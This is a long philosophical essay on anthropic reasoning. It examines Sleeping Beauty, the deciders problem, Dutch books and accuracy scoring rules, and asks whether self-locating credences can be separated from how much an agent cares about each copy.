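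Armstrong claims only that agents who follow ADT can secure certain gains, not that it is the ideal decision theory. He also leaves open how agents with different aims would choose a linking. They may prefer different ones, and would first need an agreed way of dividing the benefits.

A waking Beauty who does have a credence in tails can also take her other awakening into account, and then she has to be careful not to count it twice. Suppose she cares about both awakenings. Her break-even price for the tails coupon depends on her credence and on whether she counts the linked purchase:

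| Credence in tails | Price if she counts only this coupon | Price if she counts both coupons on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/5 |

When Beauty wakes, she reaches the price she wanted on Sunday, two-thirds of a pound, if she is a halfer who counts both coupons or a thirder who counts one. Armstrong notes that combining SSA with EDT generally leads to the same decisions as combining SIA with CDT. A thirder who counts both coupons would pay up to 80p for each, but on Sunday she would have expected to lose 12.5p by paying 75p.

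Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, defends the thirder who counts both. He thinks it would be bizarre to adjust your beliefs about the world to fit how much you care about correlated choices. He also argues that an expected loss from an earlier standpoint is irrelevant if you never occupied that standpoint, which applies most obviously to the people from the machine, who did not exist on Sunday. He quotes the philosopher Brian Hedden, who would extend the point to Beauty. A group can predictably do badly without any of its members being irrational, and Hedden sees no important difference between several people and one person at several times.

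A commenter objected that the second tails awakening can be accounted for by doubling either the probability of tails or the stakes, and that doing both is a mistake. The objection is right if the aim is to carry out Sunday's plan, but DiGiovanni denies that this has to be the aim. If he is right, the derivation shows what Beauty would want on Sunday, and anyone who uses it to explain her credences on Monday still has to say why she should then act on what she wanted on Sunday.

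### The deciders

Copies and amnesia don't cause all of these difficulties. The evidence is a puzzle that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, designed to show that agents shouldn't update on which copy they are. An unknown digit of pi determines whether 18 copies of you will be in green rooms and 2 in red, or 2 in green and 18 in red. The copies in green rooms can agree to pay $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red one. If you wake in a green room, you should apparently be 90% sure that most of the rooms are green, and agreeing then has an expected value of $5.60 for the whole group. But before the copying, when the two possibilities are equally likely, the same plan has an expected value of −$20.

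In *Actually... how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, LessWrong commenter Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people who each draw a marble from a bucket. The bucket holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red or the reverse, and those who draw green face the same choice. The numbers and the conflict are the same. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good point, since anyone who draws a green marble should be 90% confident that the bucket was mostly green.

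*Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem*, a later LessWrong post, gives a simpler version. Ten people who want to help a charity go into separate rooms, and someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of the ten becomes a "decider", and on tails nine of them do. Each person learns only whether he is a decider, and each decider then says "yea" or "nay". If they all say "nay", the charity gets $700. If they all say "yea", it gets $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

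Beforehand, a plan to say "yea" is worth ½ × 1,000 + ½ × 100 = $550, so the group should plan to say "nay" and collect $700. Suppose you then learn that you are a decider. You had a 90% chance of becoming one on tails and a 10% chance on heads, so you should be 90% sure of tails. It seems that "yea" is now worth 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, and you should abandon the plan.

Nobody in this story has a copy or loses any memories. You know who you are, and you have ordinary evidence about a coin toss. The 90% follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, though some commenters looked for a mistake in the figure.

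The trouble comes from how you use the 90% probability of tails. On tails you are one of nine people who produce the $1,000 together, and each of the nine could credit himself with all of it by the same calculation. If you hold the others' choices fixed instead, the answer depends on what you think they will do. When any other deciders are sure to say "yea", saying "yea" is worth $910 and "nay" only $70. When they are sure to say "nay", "yea" is worth $10 and "nay" $700. You should match them in either case, so this reasoning doesn't determine which answer the group should choose.

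Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky, who at first disliked the idea, that agents in the green rooms might divide responsibility for their joint actions. Applied to the deciders, this gives each of them a ninth of the credit on tails. "Yea" is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 and "nay" is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140, so the original plan of "nay" is again better. Dividing by nine cancels the ninefold increase in the odds of tails. The arithmetic is the same as when Beauty averages over her awakenings.

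The deciders' joint choice implies a probability of 1/2 for tails, although each of them believes in tails to degree 0.9. That belief would show up in private bets. A decider buying a tails coupon, with no stake in anyone else's, should pay up to 90p. So when people choose together, their odds can differ from their beliefs, and nobody concludes that the 0.9 was a measure of concern. A thirder can say the same about Beauty, whose credence in tails might stay at 2/3 while the price she should pay varies with how her two purchases combine. The fact that her odds depend on what she cares about is therefore weak evidence that her credence consists in caring.

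The comparison isn't perfect. A private bet reveals a decider's belief because it's obvious who gets the money. To set up a private bet for Monday's Beauty, you first have to decide whether Tuesday's Beauty is someone else. A defender of the caring view can say that until you decide this, no bet on the coin will isolate Beauty's belief.

### Which prior?

All of these calculations start from P(world). With a fair coin, everyone in the Sleeping Beauty debate accepts 1/2 as the probability before the experiment. But Armstrong also applies ADT to cosmology, using Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. In the story, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics gives no reason to prefer either theory. Physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which is true when a philosopher who believes in SIA announces that the universe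 is almost certainly the larger one.

Armstrong supposes there is one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger. If they care about their total winnings, each should bet on the larger universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one, because every win there is repeated a trillion trillion times. He finds this no more puzzling than other cases that combine a tiny probability with an enormous stake. However, his calculation starts with equal probabilities for the two theories, even though no coin toss made them equally likely.

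Armstrong says that these starting probabilities are the ones an outsider would assign, someone who doesn't exist in any of the worlds or who ignores the fact that he exists. Carlsmith, who prefers to keep credences, values and decision theories separate, worries about where these probabilities come from. You need some credences to work out what to commit to, and he asks which ones you should use. He also worries that the standpoint from which you make the commitment might raise anthropic questions of its own.

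Planning bets in advance can itself require an anthropic probability. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty learns that the researchers tossed another fair coin on Friday. If it landed tails, they made a second Beauty, who is now hearing the same news in another room. Beauty needs a probability for Friday's coin before she can plan any bets that depend on it, and a halfer and a thirder would give her different ones. She could use the probability she would have given on Thursday, before the toss, when there was certainly only one of her. A cosmologist can't do the same, because nobody was around before the universe to say how likely it was to contain a trillion people.

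Dai raised a related problem in the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. DiGiovanni had said that if you decide to stop updating, you should keep the probabilities you have at that point. Dai replied that you might then think you would have made the same decision at fifteen, had you known about the idea, and he saw nothing to stop you from going back to the probabilities you had then. DiGiovanni didn't think there was any mistake to correct, since your fifteen-year-old self's point of view is no longer yours. Which probabilities you keep can change your decision. A decider who stops updating before he learns his role starts from 1/2 and says "nay", while one who stops just afterwards starts from 0.9 and, if he treats the group's choice as his own, says "yea".

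SIA and SSA both start with a prior over worlds, so Carlsmith's questions don't favour believers in self-locating credences over Armstrong. The questions do limit what the derivation can establish. It replaces the credence about which copy you are with a weight of concern, but it still needs an ordinary belief about which world is real. Someone who holds the caring view only about the split between copies can accept that. It is harder for her to accept that, in cosmology, it may be impossible to form this belief without taking a side on anthropics, because the belief she relies on could then contain the kind of credence she wanted to explain.

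One way out is to treat P(world) as a caring weight as well, as Matolcsi does in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He argues that it would be "cheating" to begin with a prior that favours simple worlds, because simplicity appeals to us only after we have seen how well physics works. He gives such worlds only about 0.1% of his concern but acts almost entirely as if he lived in one, because he thinks most of his influence comes from them. If he cared most about dramatic worlds, he would expect to affect them most when surrounded by dragons, but he sees objects falling at the same rate instead. He guesses that this observation alone raises the share of his influence that comes from simple worlds to about 80%, and that the share reaches about 99% once he allows for having so little idea how to help the other kinds.

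This removes the need for an outsider's probabilities, but the 1/2 for heads in the coupon calculation would now measure how much Beauty cares about the heads world. She would need a reason to care equally about the heads and tails worlds when the coin is fair, and nine times as much about the heads world when the coin is weighted to land heads 90% of the time.

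## Whether choices can separate belief from concern

Someone who watched all of Beauty's bets could work out her implied probabilities, but these mix what she believes with what she cares about. The main argument for the caring view starts from this mixture and draws a conclusion about Beauty herself:

1. Her choices fix only the product of credence and value.
2. Whatever her choices can't fix is not a further fact about her.
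3. So she has no self-locating credence apart from how much she cares about each copy.

Premise 1 is largely arithmetic. Most of the disagreement is about Premise 2, which is a claim about what it takes to have a belief.

### Different beliefs, same bets

Ravi and Tom each go through the two-room experiment. On waking, Ravi gives each room a credence of 1/2, but he cares twice as much about his comfort if he is in room A. Tom gives room A a credence of 2/3 and room B 1/3, and he cares equally about his comfort in either room. Both think only of themselves and ignore what the other copy will choose. A benefactor will heat either room A, which gives its occupant 3 units of comfort, or room B, which gives its occupant 5.

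Ravi values heating A at ½ × 2 × 3 = 3 and heating B at ½ × 1 × 5 = 2.5. Tom values them at 2 and about 1.67, so both choose A. If the heater in B gave 7 units instead, both would choose B. Ravi's totals are always 1.5 times Tom's, so they will make the same choice on any offer of this kind.

Economists faced the same problem long before anyone applied it to copies. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published what became the standard theory of inferring probabilities from choices. He separated states (ways the world might be, such as wet or dry) from consequences (what happens to you, such as getting £10). An act gives you some consequence in each state. Savage proved that if your preferences between acts obey certain axioms, you choose as if you assigned a probability to every state and a utility to every consequence, then picked the act with the highest expected utility.

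His probabilities are unique only if each consequence is worth the same to you in every state. Suppose a woman would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if it stays dry. She may think rain is more likely, or she may need the money for a taxi when it rains. If she gives rain a probability of 1/2 and money is worth twice as much to her when it rains, she will bet exactly like someone who gives rain 2/3 and values money equally in any weather. Economists call utility state-dependent when the same consequence is worth more in one state than in another.

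As *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out, Savage's axioms don't imply that utility is the same in every state, so no pattern of choices can confirm that it is. Suppose we multiply each state's probability by a positive number, which can differ between states, and divide the utility of every outcome in that state by the same number. Each product of probability and utility stays the same, so after we rescale the new probabilities to add up to one, they and the new utilities fit the same choices as before. We can pick the numbers in infinitely many ways, so infinitely many sets of probabilities fit those choices.

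In the rain example, you could look for a prize that the woman wants equally whether or not it rains. You couldn't tell from her choices alone that you had found one, but you could make a sensible guess. It's harder to know what to look for in Ravi's case, because what varies is how much he cares about the person who gets the prize.

Savage's separation of states from consequences can also hide the problem. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* warns that this separation makes the complexity of human values easy to overlook. Suppose Ravi cares whether he is warm in A or warm in B. Treating "Ravi is warm" as a single consequence then misdescribes his values. Listing two consequences describes them correctly, but neither can occur in both states, so there is no consequence whose value you could hold constant across them.

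### Jeffrey's theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey removed the separation in the 1960s. In his theory, you assign a probability and a value to every proposition, including propositions about what you will do. A proposition's value is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is. You prefer X to Y if you would rather learn that X is true than that Y is.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker showed how far preferences of this sort determine the numbers behind them. Write P(X) for the probability of a proposition and V(X) for its value, and set the scale so that your prospects as a whole have a value of 0. Now pick a number *c* and define

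P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + *c*V(X)),

V′(X) = V(X) / (1 + *c*V(X)).

As long as 1 + *c*V(X) is positive for every proposition, P′ is a perfectly good set of probabilities, and V′ ranks all the propositions in the same order as V did. (The full family of Jeffrey-Bolker transformations also lets you move the zero and change the unit of value.) Suppose a copy knows that room A is warm and room B is cold, and take *c* = 1/3:

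| | In A (warm) | In B (cold) |
|---|---|---|
| Original credence | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original value | 1 | −1 |
| New credence | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| New value | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Credence × value, in both versions | 0.5 | −0.5 |

His preferences fit both the view that he thinks the two rooms equally likely and the view that he thinks the cold room is less likely but would mind it more.

People rarely notice this freedom because most of them first learn John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's version of expected utility theory, which starts with lotteries whose probabilities are already known. A commenter under *probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post about Jeffrey's theory, prefers Jeffrey's approach because it leaves some "wiggle room" between probability and preference, as he thinks real situations do.

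This freedom is limited, though. The transformation multiplies a proposition's probability by an amount that depends only on the proposition's value, so two equally good propositions keep the same ratio of probabilities. If both rooms are equally warm and a copy doesn't mind which one he is in, no choice of *c* will turn his 1/2 and 1/2 into 2/3 and 1/3. If your values have neither an upper nor a lower limit, *c* has to be 0, because any other choice would make some probability negative, and your preferences then fix your credences completely.

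Jeffrey's theory can even distinguish Ravi from Tom. Suppose being cold is worth 0 to both of them in either room. Ravi would rather learn that he is warm in A than that he is warm in B, while Tom is indifferent. Savage's theory cannot represent Ravi's preference, because it is about which state is actual, and nobody can choose that.

So premise 1 holds if "choices" means choices between acts, but it is much weaker if the word covers everything a person would be glad or sorry to learn. A defender of the caring view can insist on the narrow meaning, since no copy can choose which copy he is. But premise 2 then implies that Ravi's preference for being warm in A is not a fact about him, and the caring view needs just that kind of concern.

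### A third unknown

Ravi and Tom both ignored the other copy's choice. If you don't know whether an agent does that, her bets tell you even less.

Like the coupon prices, the odds Beauty accepts in a bet depend on whether she counts both awakenings on tails. In Carlsmith's example, the bet costs her $10 on tails each time she wakes. A halfer who follows EDT and cares equally about all her awakenings expects to lose $20 in total on tails, so she needs a $20 prize on heads to break even. She therefore bets as if heads had a probability of 1/3.

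A thirder who reasons the same way turns down even the $20 prize, because ⅓ × 20 − ⅔ × 20 is negative. She needs a $40 prize to break even, so she bets as if heads had a probability of 1/5, which nobody in the debate thinks is the right credence for Beauty.

SSA does not always prevent this. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but ring a bell when they wake her on the Tuesday after heads. If she wakes and hears no bell, she can rule out one of four equally likely situations. If the reference class includes all four awakenings, SSA then gives heads a probability of 1/3, as SIA does, and an altruistic follower of EDT again bets at 1/5.

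You might first try to find out Beauty's decision theory by watching her in a problem without copies, usually Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an open box contains $1,000, and you can take either a closed box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Someone who follows EDT takes only the closed box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Someone who follows CDT takes both, because the choice can't affect what is already in the closed box.

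Unfortunately, this problem may have copies in it after all. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that the predictor might make its prediction by running a simulation of you, and you might be the simulation. Your choice would then cause the predictor to fill the box. Let *s* be your credence that you are the simulation, and suppose that you care about the money the person outside will get. Taking only the closed box gains 1,000,000 × *s* in expectation and gives up 1,000 × (1 − *s*), so CDT recommends it if *s* is above 1/1,001. Someone who takes one box may therefore be following EDT, or she may be following CDT while having a small credence that she is the simulation and caring about the person outside.

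### Dutch books

One way to narrow down the possible explanations is to rule out combinations of credence and decision theory that would cost an agent money for nothing. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though each looks worth taking when offered. In copying cases, the bookmaker has to offer the same bet at every awakening that feels the same. Otherwise Beauty could learn which day it was from the offer, or the bookmaker would be exploiting information she doesn't have.

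The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock designed a Dutch book for a halfer who follows CDT. R. A. Briggs later found one for a thirder who follows EDT. With ten cents of profit built in to tempt her, the payoffs to Beauty are these:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: bet on Sunday | −$14.80 | +$15.10 |
| Hitchcock: bet at each awakening | +$10.10 | −$9.90 |
| **Total** | **−$4.70** | **−$4.70** |
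| Briggs: bet on Sunday | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Briggs: bet at each awakening | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| **Total** | **−$4.70** | **−$4.70** |

Both Sunday bets are slightly favourable at even odds, so anyone would take them. On waking, a halfer who counts only the bet in front of her accepts Hitchcock's second bet, because she would win $10.10 on heads and lose $9.90 on tails. A halfer who counts both tails bets refuses, because she would lose $19.80 on tails. In Briggs's book, a thirder who counts both tails bets accepts, because she expects to gain ⅓ × (−19.90) + ⅔ × 10.20, or about 17 cents. A thirder who counts only one refuses, because she expects to lose more than $3.

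Briggs concluded that followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers. The conclusion about EDT applies only to halfers who keep their credence in heads at 1/2 even when they learn that it is Monday. Kai Draper and Joel Pust pointed out that a halfer whose credence then rises to 2/3 will accept bets that guarantee a loss. On Sunday she will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 on tails. On Monday, once she knows the day, she will pay about 67 cents for a ticket worth $1 on heads. She has then spent about $1.17 and is certain to get back $1.

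Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer extended the question from bets to decision problems in general, asking which combinations of anthropic theory and decision theory can lead an agent to the policy she would have chosen in advance. *Anthropics*, an Effective Altruism Forum post explaining the main theories, draws on their work to pair SIA with CDT, and EDT with the version of SSA whose reference class contains only observers with exactly your evidence. No standard decision theory leads to that policy when combined with SSA with a wider reference class. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, study essentially the same two pairings, under the names "generalized thirding" and "generalized double halving", as ways for a forgetful player to choose a policy.

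These results support premise 1 more than they weaken it. They rule out the Beauty who bets at 1/5, but the two remaining combinations recommend the same bets in Sleeping Beauty. So if a Beauty never wastes money, you can't tell from her bets whether her credence in heads is 1/2 or 1/3.

Some cases separate belief from concern. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (*de se* beliefs are self-locating ones), Conitzer (2015) imagines a three-sided coin that is equally likely to land heads, tails or edge. On heads Beauty wakes once, in what we can call a red room. On tails she wakes once, in a blue room. On edge she wakes once in each room. Every time she wakes, she presses Left or Right. Each press of Left pays $3 if the coin landed heads or tails, and each press of Right pays $2 if it landed edge. Before the toss, the expected value of always pressing Left is ⅔ × $3 =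 $2. The expected value of always pressing Right is ⅓ × $4 = $1.33, since she presses twice on edge.

Now suppose she follows EDT and wakes in the red room. Tails is ruled out, so she gives heads and edge 1/2 each. Pressing Left is worth $1.50. Her situation in the blue room would mirror this one, so if she presses Right here, she would surely press Right there too, which makes Right worth ½ × 4 = $2. She presses Right, and does worse than she could have by planning in advance. Halfers and thirders agree about her credences here, since she wakes in the red room only once under either heads or edge, so the fault must lie in how she counts her choices. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, used the same idea to build a full Dutch book against followers of EDT, whether they are halfers or thirders.

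A follower of CDT who is a thirder avoids this trap. Conitzer proves that she always does as well as her best advance plan in what he calls additive games, where her choice at one awakening affects neither the payoffs from her choices at other awakenings nor what she will know when she makes them. He doesn't think this settles what Beauty's credence should be, since a halfer could deny that a waking Beauty should care about her advance plan. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* similarly argues that a Dutch book against Beauty doesn't show that she is irrational, at least if she is a halfer.

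### From "choices can't tell" to "there is no fact"

You can't work out a rectangular field's length or width from its area alone, but the field still has both, and you could measure them. According to Premise 2, credence and concern are different, because once you know their product there is nothing more to find out. That claim needs an argument, and *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* doesn't supply one. Its conclusion about Savage is only that we can't test whether his probabilities match a person's beliefs, even if those beliefs are psychologically real and have exact strengths.

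The usual argument is that we attribute credences and values to people to explain what they do, so a credence is just whatever combines with your values to produce your preferences. But all the rival sets of numbers fit this definition equally well. Someone who adopts it has to say either that Tom has all of those credences at once, or that we pick one set by convention, perhaps by agreeing to treat comfort as equally valuable in both rooms. Under that convention, the numbers for Ravi are 2/3 and 1/3, and we would call them credences.

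This is awkward for the caring view in particular. If choices fix only the product of credence and concern, they settle Ravi's concern no better than his credence. They give no reason to drop the credence and keep the concern, since you could just as well keep the credence and say there is no further fact about how he divides his concern. Dai's reason for keeping the concern was that arbitrary values are easier to excuse than arbitrary beliefs, but a credence of 1/2 for each of two identical rooms doesn't look arbitrary.

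Conitzer suggests isolating belief by holding concern fixed. In his example, a rational but extremely short-sighted Beauty cares only about the next few minutes, and the researchers reward her with chocolate immediately after each choice. What she does at other awakenings makes no difference to her, so her choices reveal her credence whichever decision theory she follows. If she knows that she will get chocolate only on Tuesday, she will hope that today is Tuesday. Jeffrey's theory takes this kind of preference into account, but Savage's does not.

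But her choices alone don't show that she is short-sighted. If she bets like a thirder, she makes the same bets as a Beauty who cares about every awakening and follows a plan she made on Sunday. Conitzer's method works only if we can learn what she cares about in some other way, such as by her telling us. Anyone who accepts that we can has given up premise 2 for concern, and would need a reason to keep it for belief. Conitzer himself warns that, under such extreme assumptions, we may learn little from an example that we couldn't learn by asking about her credence directly.

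### Beliefs that don't depend on decisions

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* includes a more direct argument against the idea that beliefs matter only through choices. DiGiovanni criticizes what he calls pragmatism, the view that you should adopt a rule for forming anthropic beliefs only if you use it to choose your acts and it leads you to choose well. Pragmatism is about which beliefs are justified and premise 2 is about which beliefs exist, but both make the answer depend entirely on choices.

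He replies that beliefs may be basic. You work out how confident you are in various hypotheses, check the results against principles of reasoning that you accept on reflection, and then do whatever seems best given what you believe. He asks whether you would abandon those principles if your whole life consisted of a single decision, so that no one could exploit you through a series of bets. He adds that pragmatists have basic principles too. A Dutch book spread over several days counts against your beliefs only if your choices on different days ought to fit together, or ought to look good from Sunday's point of view, and no Dutch book can prove that they ought to.

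Conitzer has an example that supports him. Beauty knows she will wake exactly three times, and no coin is tossed. Each time she presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. She follows CDT and assumes that her other two choices match each other. Pressing Right now then gains her $100 whether the other two are both Left ($300 instead of $200) or both Right ($100 instead of nothing). So she always presses Right and ends up with $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left.

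Suppose there is a 99% chance that Beauty is playing this game and a 1% chance that she is playing a simpler one, which pays $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty who has the probabilities right still presses Right every time and can expect $99. A Beauty who has them backwards is 99% sure she is playing the simpler game, so she presses Left every time and can expect 0.99 × 200 + 0.01 × 300 = $201. The credences that earn the most here are plainly wrong. You could blame CDT for that, but then you are judging her credences by something other than what they earn.

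DiGiovanni also objects that a pragmatist's beliefs would have to depend on her views about decision theory. If followers of CDT should be thirders and followers of EDT should be halfers, someone undecided between the two theories would have to adjust her confidence that a coin landed heads whenever a paper on causation changed how plausible she found each theory. He can't think of any other subject where beliefs should work like that.

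Credences chosen to produce good bets would also have to depend on how generous the person is. One case adds a bet to the story in which God gives a red jacket to one person in ten on heads and to all ten on tails. Each person in red can accept a bet that wins some amount on heads and loses $1 on tails. Before the toss, the bet is worth accepting only if it wins more than $10, because each person has just a one in ten chance of wearing red on heads. Suppose a woman in red follows EDT but doesn't treat her jacket as evidence about the coin, so her credence in heads stays at 1/2. If she cares about all ten people and expects them to choose as she does, she counts a $10 loss on tails and accepts the bet only if it wins more than $10. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts anything over $1. So a credence of 1/2 leads her to bet well only if she is generous.

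Someone who holds the caring view expects the probability to depend on whom she cares about, but she has to accept a strange consequence. If Beauty used to add up her awakenings and now averages them, the view implies that she has become more confident that the coin landed heads, though she has learned nothing about the coin and has only changed her mind about what matters. Carlsmith compares the difference between belief and concern to the difference between believing that a dog exists and loving it. You can bet at the odds you want without changing what you believe.

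DiGiovanni's defence doesn't show that every self-locating credence is basic. In the discussion under his post, he took the first reading on Dai's list, on which there is one real world and probabilities are beliefs about what it is like. He said that forming beliefs didn't seem to him to involve asking how much he cared about different worlds. He was less firm about copying. He thought he would experience what one of the copies experienced, but he also found it reasonable to say that there is no fact about which copy's experiences will be his.

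### What happens to rain?

The argument from choices also applies to cases without copies. The woman who needs a taxi if it rains bets like someone who is two-thirds sure of rain, just as Ravi bets like Tom. If premise 2 shows that Tom has no credence about his room beyond his concern, it shows that she has no credence about the weather either.

Anyone who takes Dai's fourth reading accepts this and doesn't have to explain what makes rain different. But then the argument no longer shows anything special about anthropic probability. Someone who thinks we obviously have beliefs about the weather will conclude that premise 2 is false.

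Others, like Armstrong, drop only the anthropic probabilities. *Anthropics* also recommends reasoning about decisions without them, but every theory it describes starts with ordinary probabilities for worlds. Neither position needs premise 2. Anyone who uses that premise to reject credences about which room they are in needs to explain why it doesn't also rule out credences about the weather.

There is a fact about which room a copy is in, just as there is a fact about whether it will rain. If each of the two copies says "I am in room A", only one of them is right, even though they agree about what the whole world is like.

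A more promising reason is that some interpretations of a person's choices are much stranger than others. Needing a taxi explains why the woman wants money more when it rains, but it would be very odd if she also wanted chocolate, praise and her friends' happiness exactly twice as much. If she bets on all of these at the same odds, we conclude that she thinks rain is likely. Her choices don't strictly rule out that she values everything more in the rain, but nobody would take that explanation seriously.

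The same standard gives an answer in the two-room case. It would be just as odd for Ravi to care twice as much about every good thing that happened to him in A. If he really bet as described, we would sensibly conclude that he thought he was probably in A. This is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the caring view only to the split between copies in a single world, because strange concerns are easiest to dismiss there.

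Ruling out strange concerns helps much less with Sleeping Beauty. A sensible person might add up her awakenings, average them, or follow EDT and count both of her bets. If Beauty bets at odds of 1/3, we can't tell which of these she is doing without learning more about her, for example by asking how likely she thinks heads is.

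## Reporting how likely it is that you are a given copy

Suppose ten copies of one man wake up in rooms that look the same from the inside, nine on the east side of a building and one on the west. A researcher asks each copy over an intercom which side he is on and how sure he is. Each says he is 90% sure he is on the east side. When they open their doors, nine find that they guessed right and one finds that he guessed wrong.

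On the caring view, the man's 90% for "east" measures how much he cares about the people on each side. But he could care more about the man on the west side than about the other nine put together and still say "east". If his answer described his values, you could check it by asking him what he valued, without looking at the room. When the tenth man learns that he is on the west side, he discovers a mistake about his location rather than about whom he loves.

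A defender can reply that people who talk about probability are rarely describing themselves. "It will probably rain" is about the weather, although it expresses the speaker's belief. Similarly, the copy's answer might express his concern without being about it. That is fair, but it doesn't explain how the answer can be wrong. "Save the man in room A!" also expresses concern, and it doesn't become false if the speaker turns out to be in room B.

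Carlsmith's halfer who follows EDT bets as if heads had probability 1/3, because she counts both of the bets she makes if the coin lands tails. But when she steps out of her room, she expects to see heads with probability 1/2, as she would after any other toss. That seems sensible, and if it is, her expectation is not just another of her bets.

Carlsmith also suggests a possible reply, that Beauty forms her expectation on behalf of both awakenings, just as she bets for both. She may want both to have accurate beliefs, and each may feel a small pang on seeing that the coin didn't land as expected. Her expectation would then be a bet with accuracy as the prize, and on tails she would have to count it twice, as she does the money. Carlsmith leaves open whether this is right. If it is, the defender has what she needs, because a bet on accuracy can express concern and still depend on the facts.

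### A report as a bet on accuracy

Scoring rules express this idea numerically. The best-known is the Brier score, which penalises a stated probability by the square of its difference from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. If you say there is an 80% chance of rain, your penalty is 0.2² = 0.04 if it rains and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

A forecaster who is 80% sure of rain and announces a probability of *q* expects a penalty of 0.8(1 − *q*)² + 0.2*q*². This is smallest when *q* is 0.8, so she does best by announcing the probability she believes. Philosophers call a scoring rule with this feature proper. If the penalty were the distance from the truth rather than its square, she would expect 0.8(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q* = 0.8 − 0.6*q*, and she would do best by claiming to be certain of rain.

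Kierland and Monton (2005), in *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs*, applied the Brier score to Sleeping Beauty. Beauty states the same probability of heads, *h*, whenever she wakes. On heads she does so once, with a penalty of (1 − *h*)², and on tails she does so twice, with a penalty of *h*² each time. If she adds up the penalties, she expects

½(1 − *h*)² + ½ × 2*h*²,

which is smallest at *h* = 1/3. If she averages the two tails penalties, she expects

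½(1 − *h*)² + ½*h*²,

which is smallest at *h* = 1/2.

The same method works for the statement "it is Monday". If her stated probability is *m*, her only penalty on heads is (1 − *m*)². On tails, her penalty is (1 − *m*)² on Monday and *m*² on Tuesday. The expected total penalty is therefore (1 − *m*)² + ½*m*², which is smallest at *m* = 2/3. The expected average penalty is ¾(1 − *m*)² + ¼*m*², which is smallest at *m* = 3/4.

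| Statement | Stated probability | Expected total penalty | Expected average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1/3 | **0.333** | 0.278 |
| Heads | 1/2 | 0.375 | **0.250** |
| It is Monday | 2/3 | **0.333** | 0.194 |
| It is Monday | 3/4 | 0.344 | **0.188** |

These results don't depend on squaring the distance. *Sleeping Beauty*, a LessWrong post on accuracy, extends the results for heads to every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which only the honest answer is best.

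They also match the prices at which Armstrong's Beauty would buy coupons, and for the same reason. Suppose each copy has a weight, and all the copies have to state the same probability for some claim. The weighted sum of their Brier penalties is smallest when that probability equals the share of the total weight held by copies for whom the claim is true. If each copy's weight is the probability of its world multiplied by how much you care about that copy, this share is the implied probability from the general formula for bets. So caring weights can reproduce Beauty's reports as well as her bets.

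### Total or average?

The defender can now say that Beauty answers 1/3 if she cares about the total accuracy of her answers across all awakenings, and 1/2 if she cares about their average accuracy.

Kierland and Monton describe the choice as one about what Beauty should care about. If she wants all her opinions to be accurate, the inaccuracy of her opinion at each awakening should matter to her. Or she might think that only her present opinion matters when she is deciding what to believe. Since she doesn't know which awakening this is, her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the awakenings it could be. They find no conclusive argument for either goal and consider both permissible.

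Kierland and Monton are less permissive when the copies are different people. In their example, God tosses a fair coin at midnight and, if it lands tails, creates a duplicate of Beauty on a duplicate planet. The arithmetic is the same, but they now accept only 1/2, because Beauty shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve someone else's. In a variant, Beauty and any duplicate will suffer pain on Monday afternoon equal to their inaccuracy about the coin. If Beauty wants as little pain in the world as possible, she has a reason on Sunday to arrange for her credence to be 1/3 on Monday. They treat this as an ordinary conflict between an ethical goal and an epistemic one. On their account, concern for a duplicate can be a reason to have a certain credence without being a reason to think it correct.

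One can argue for averaging without any concern for other awakenings. In *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, Builes argues that what you ought to believe now can't depend on whether another awakening is yours or someone else's, so you should aim only at the accuracy of your present opinion. He compares this to someone choosing selfishly between worlds without knowing which person she will be. One world contains three people with 10, 20 and 30 units of welfare, and another contains two people with 25 each. The first world has the larger total, but she would choose the second, where she can expect 25 units instead of 20. She averages to work out how well she is likely to do, without having to care about anyone else in either world.

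In a footnote, Builes adds that, strictly, the average should weight each awakening by your credence that it is the present one. The weights are equal only if you already think you are equally likely to be at either tails awakening. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use the average to explain self-locating credences, because calculating it already requires such credences.

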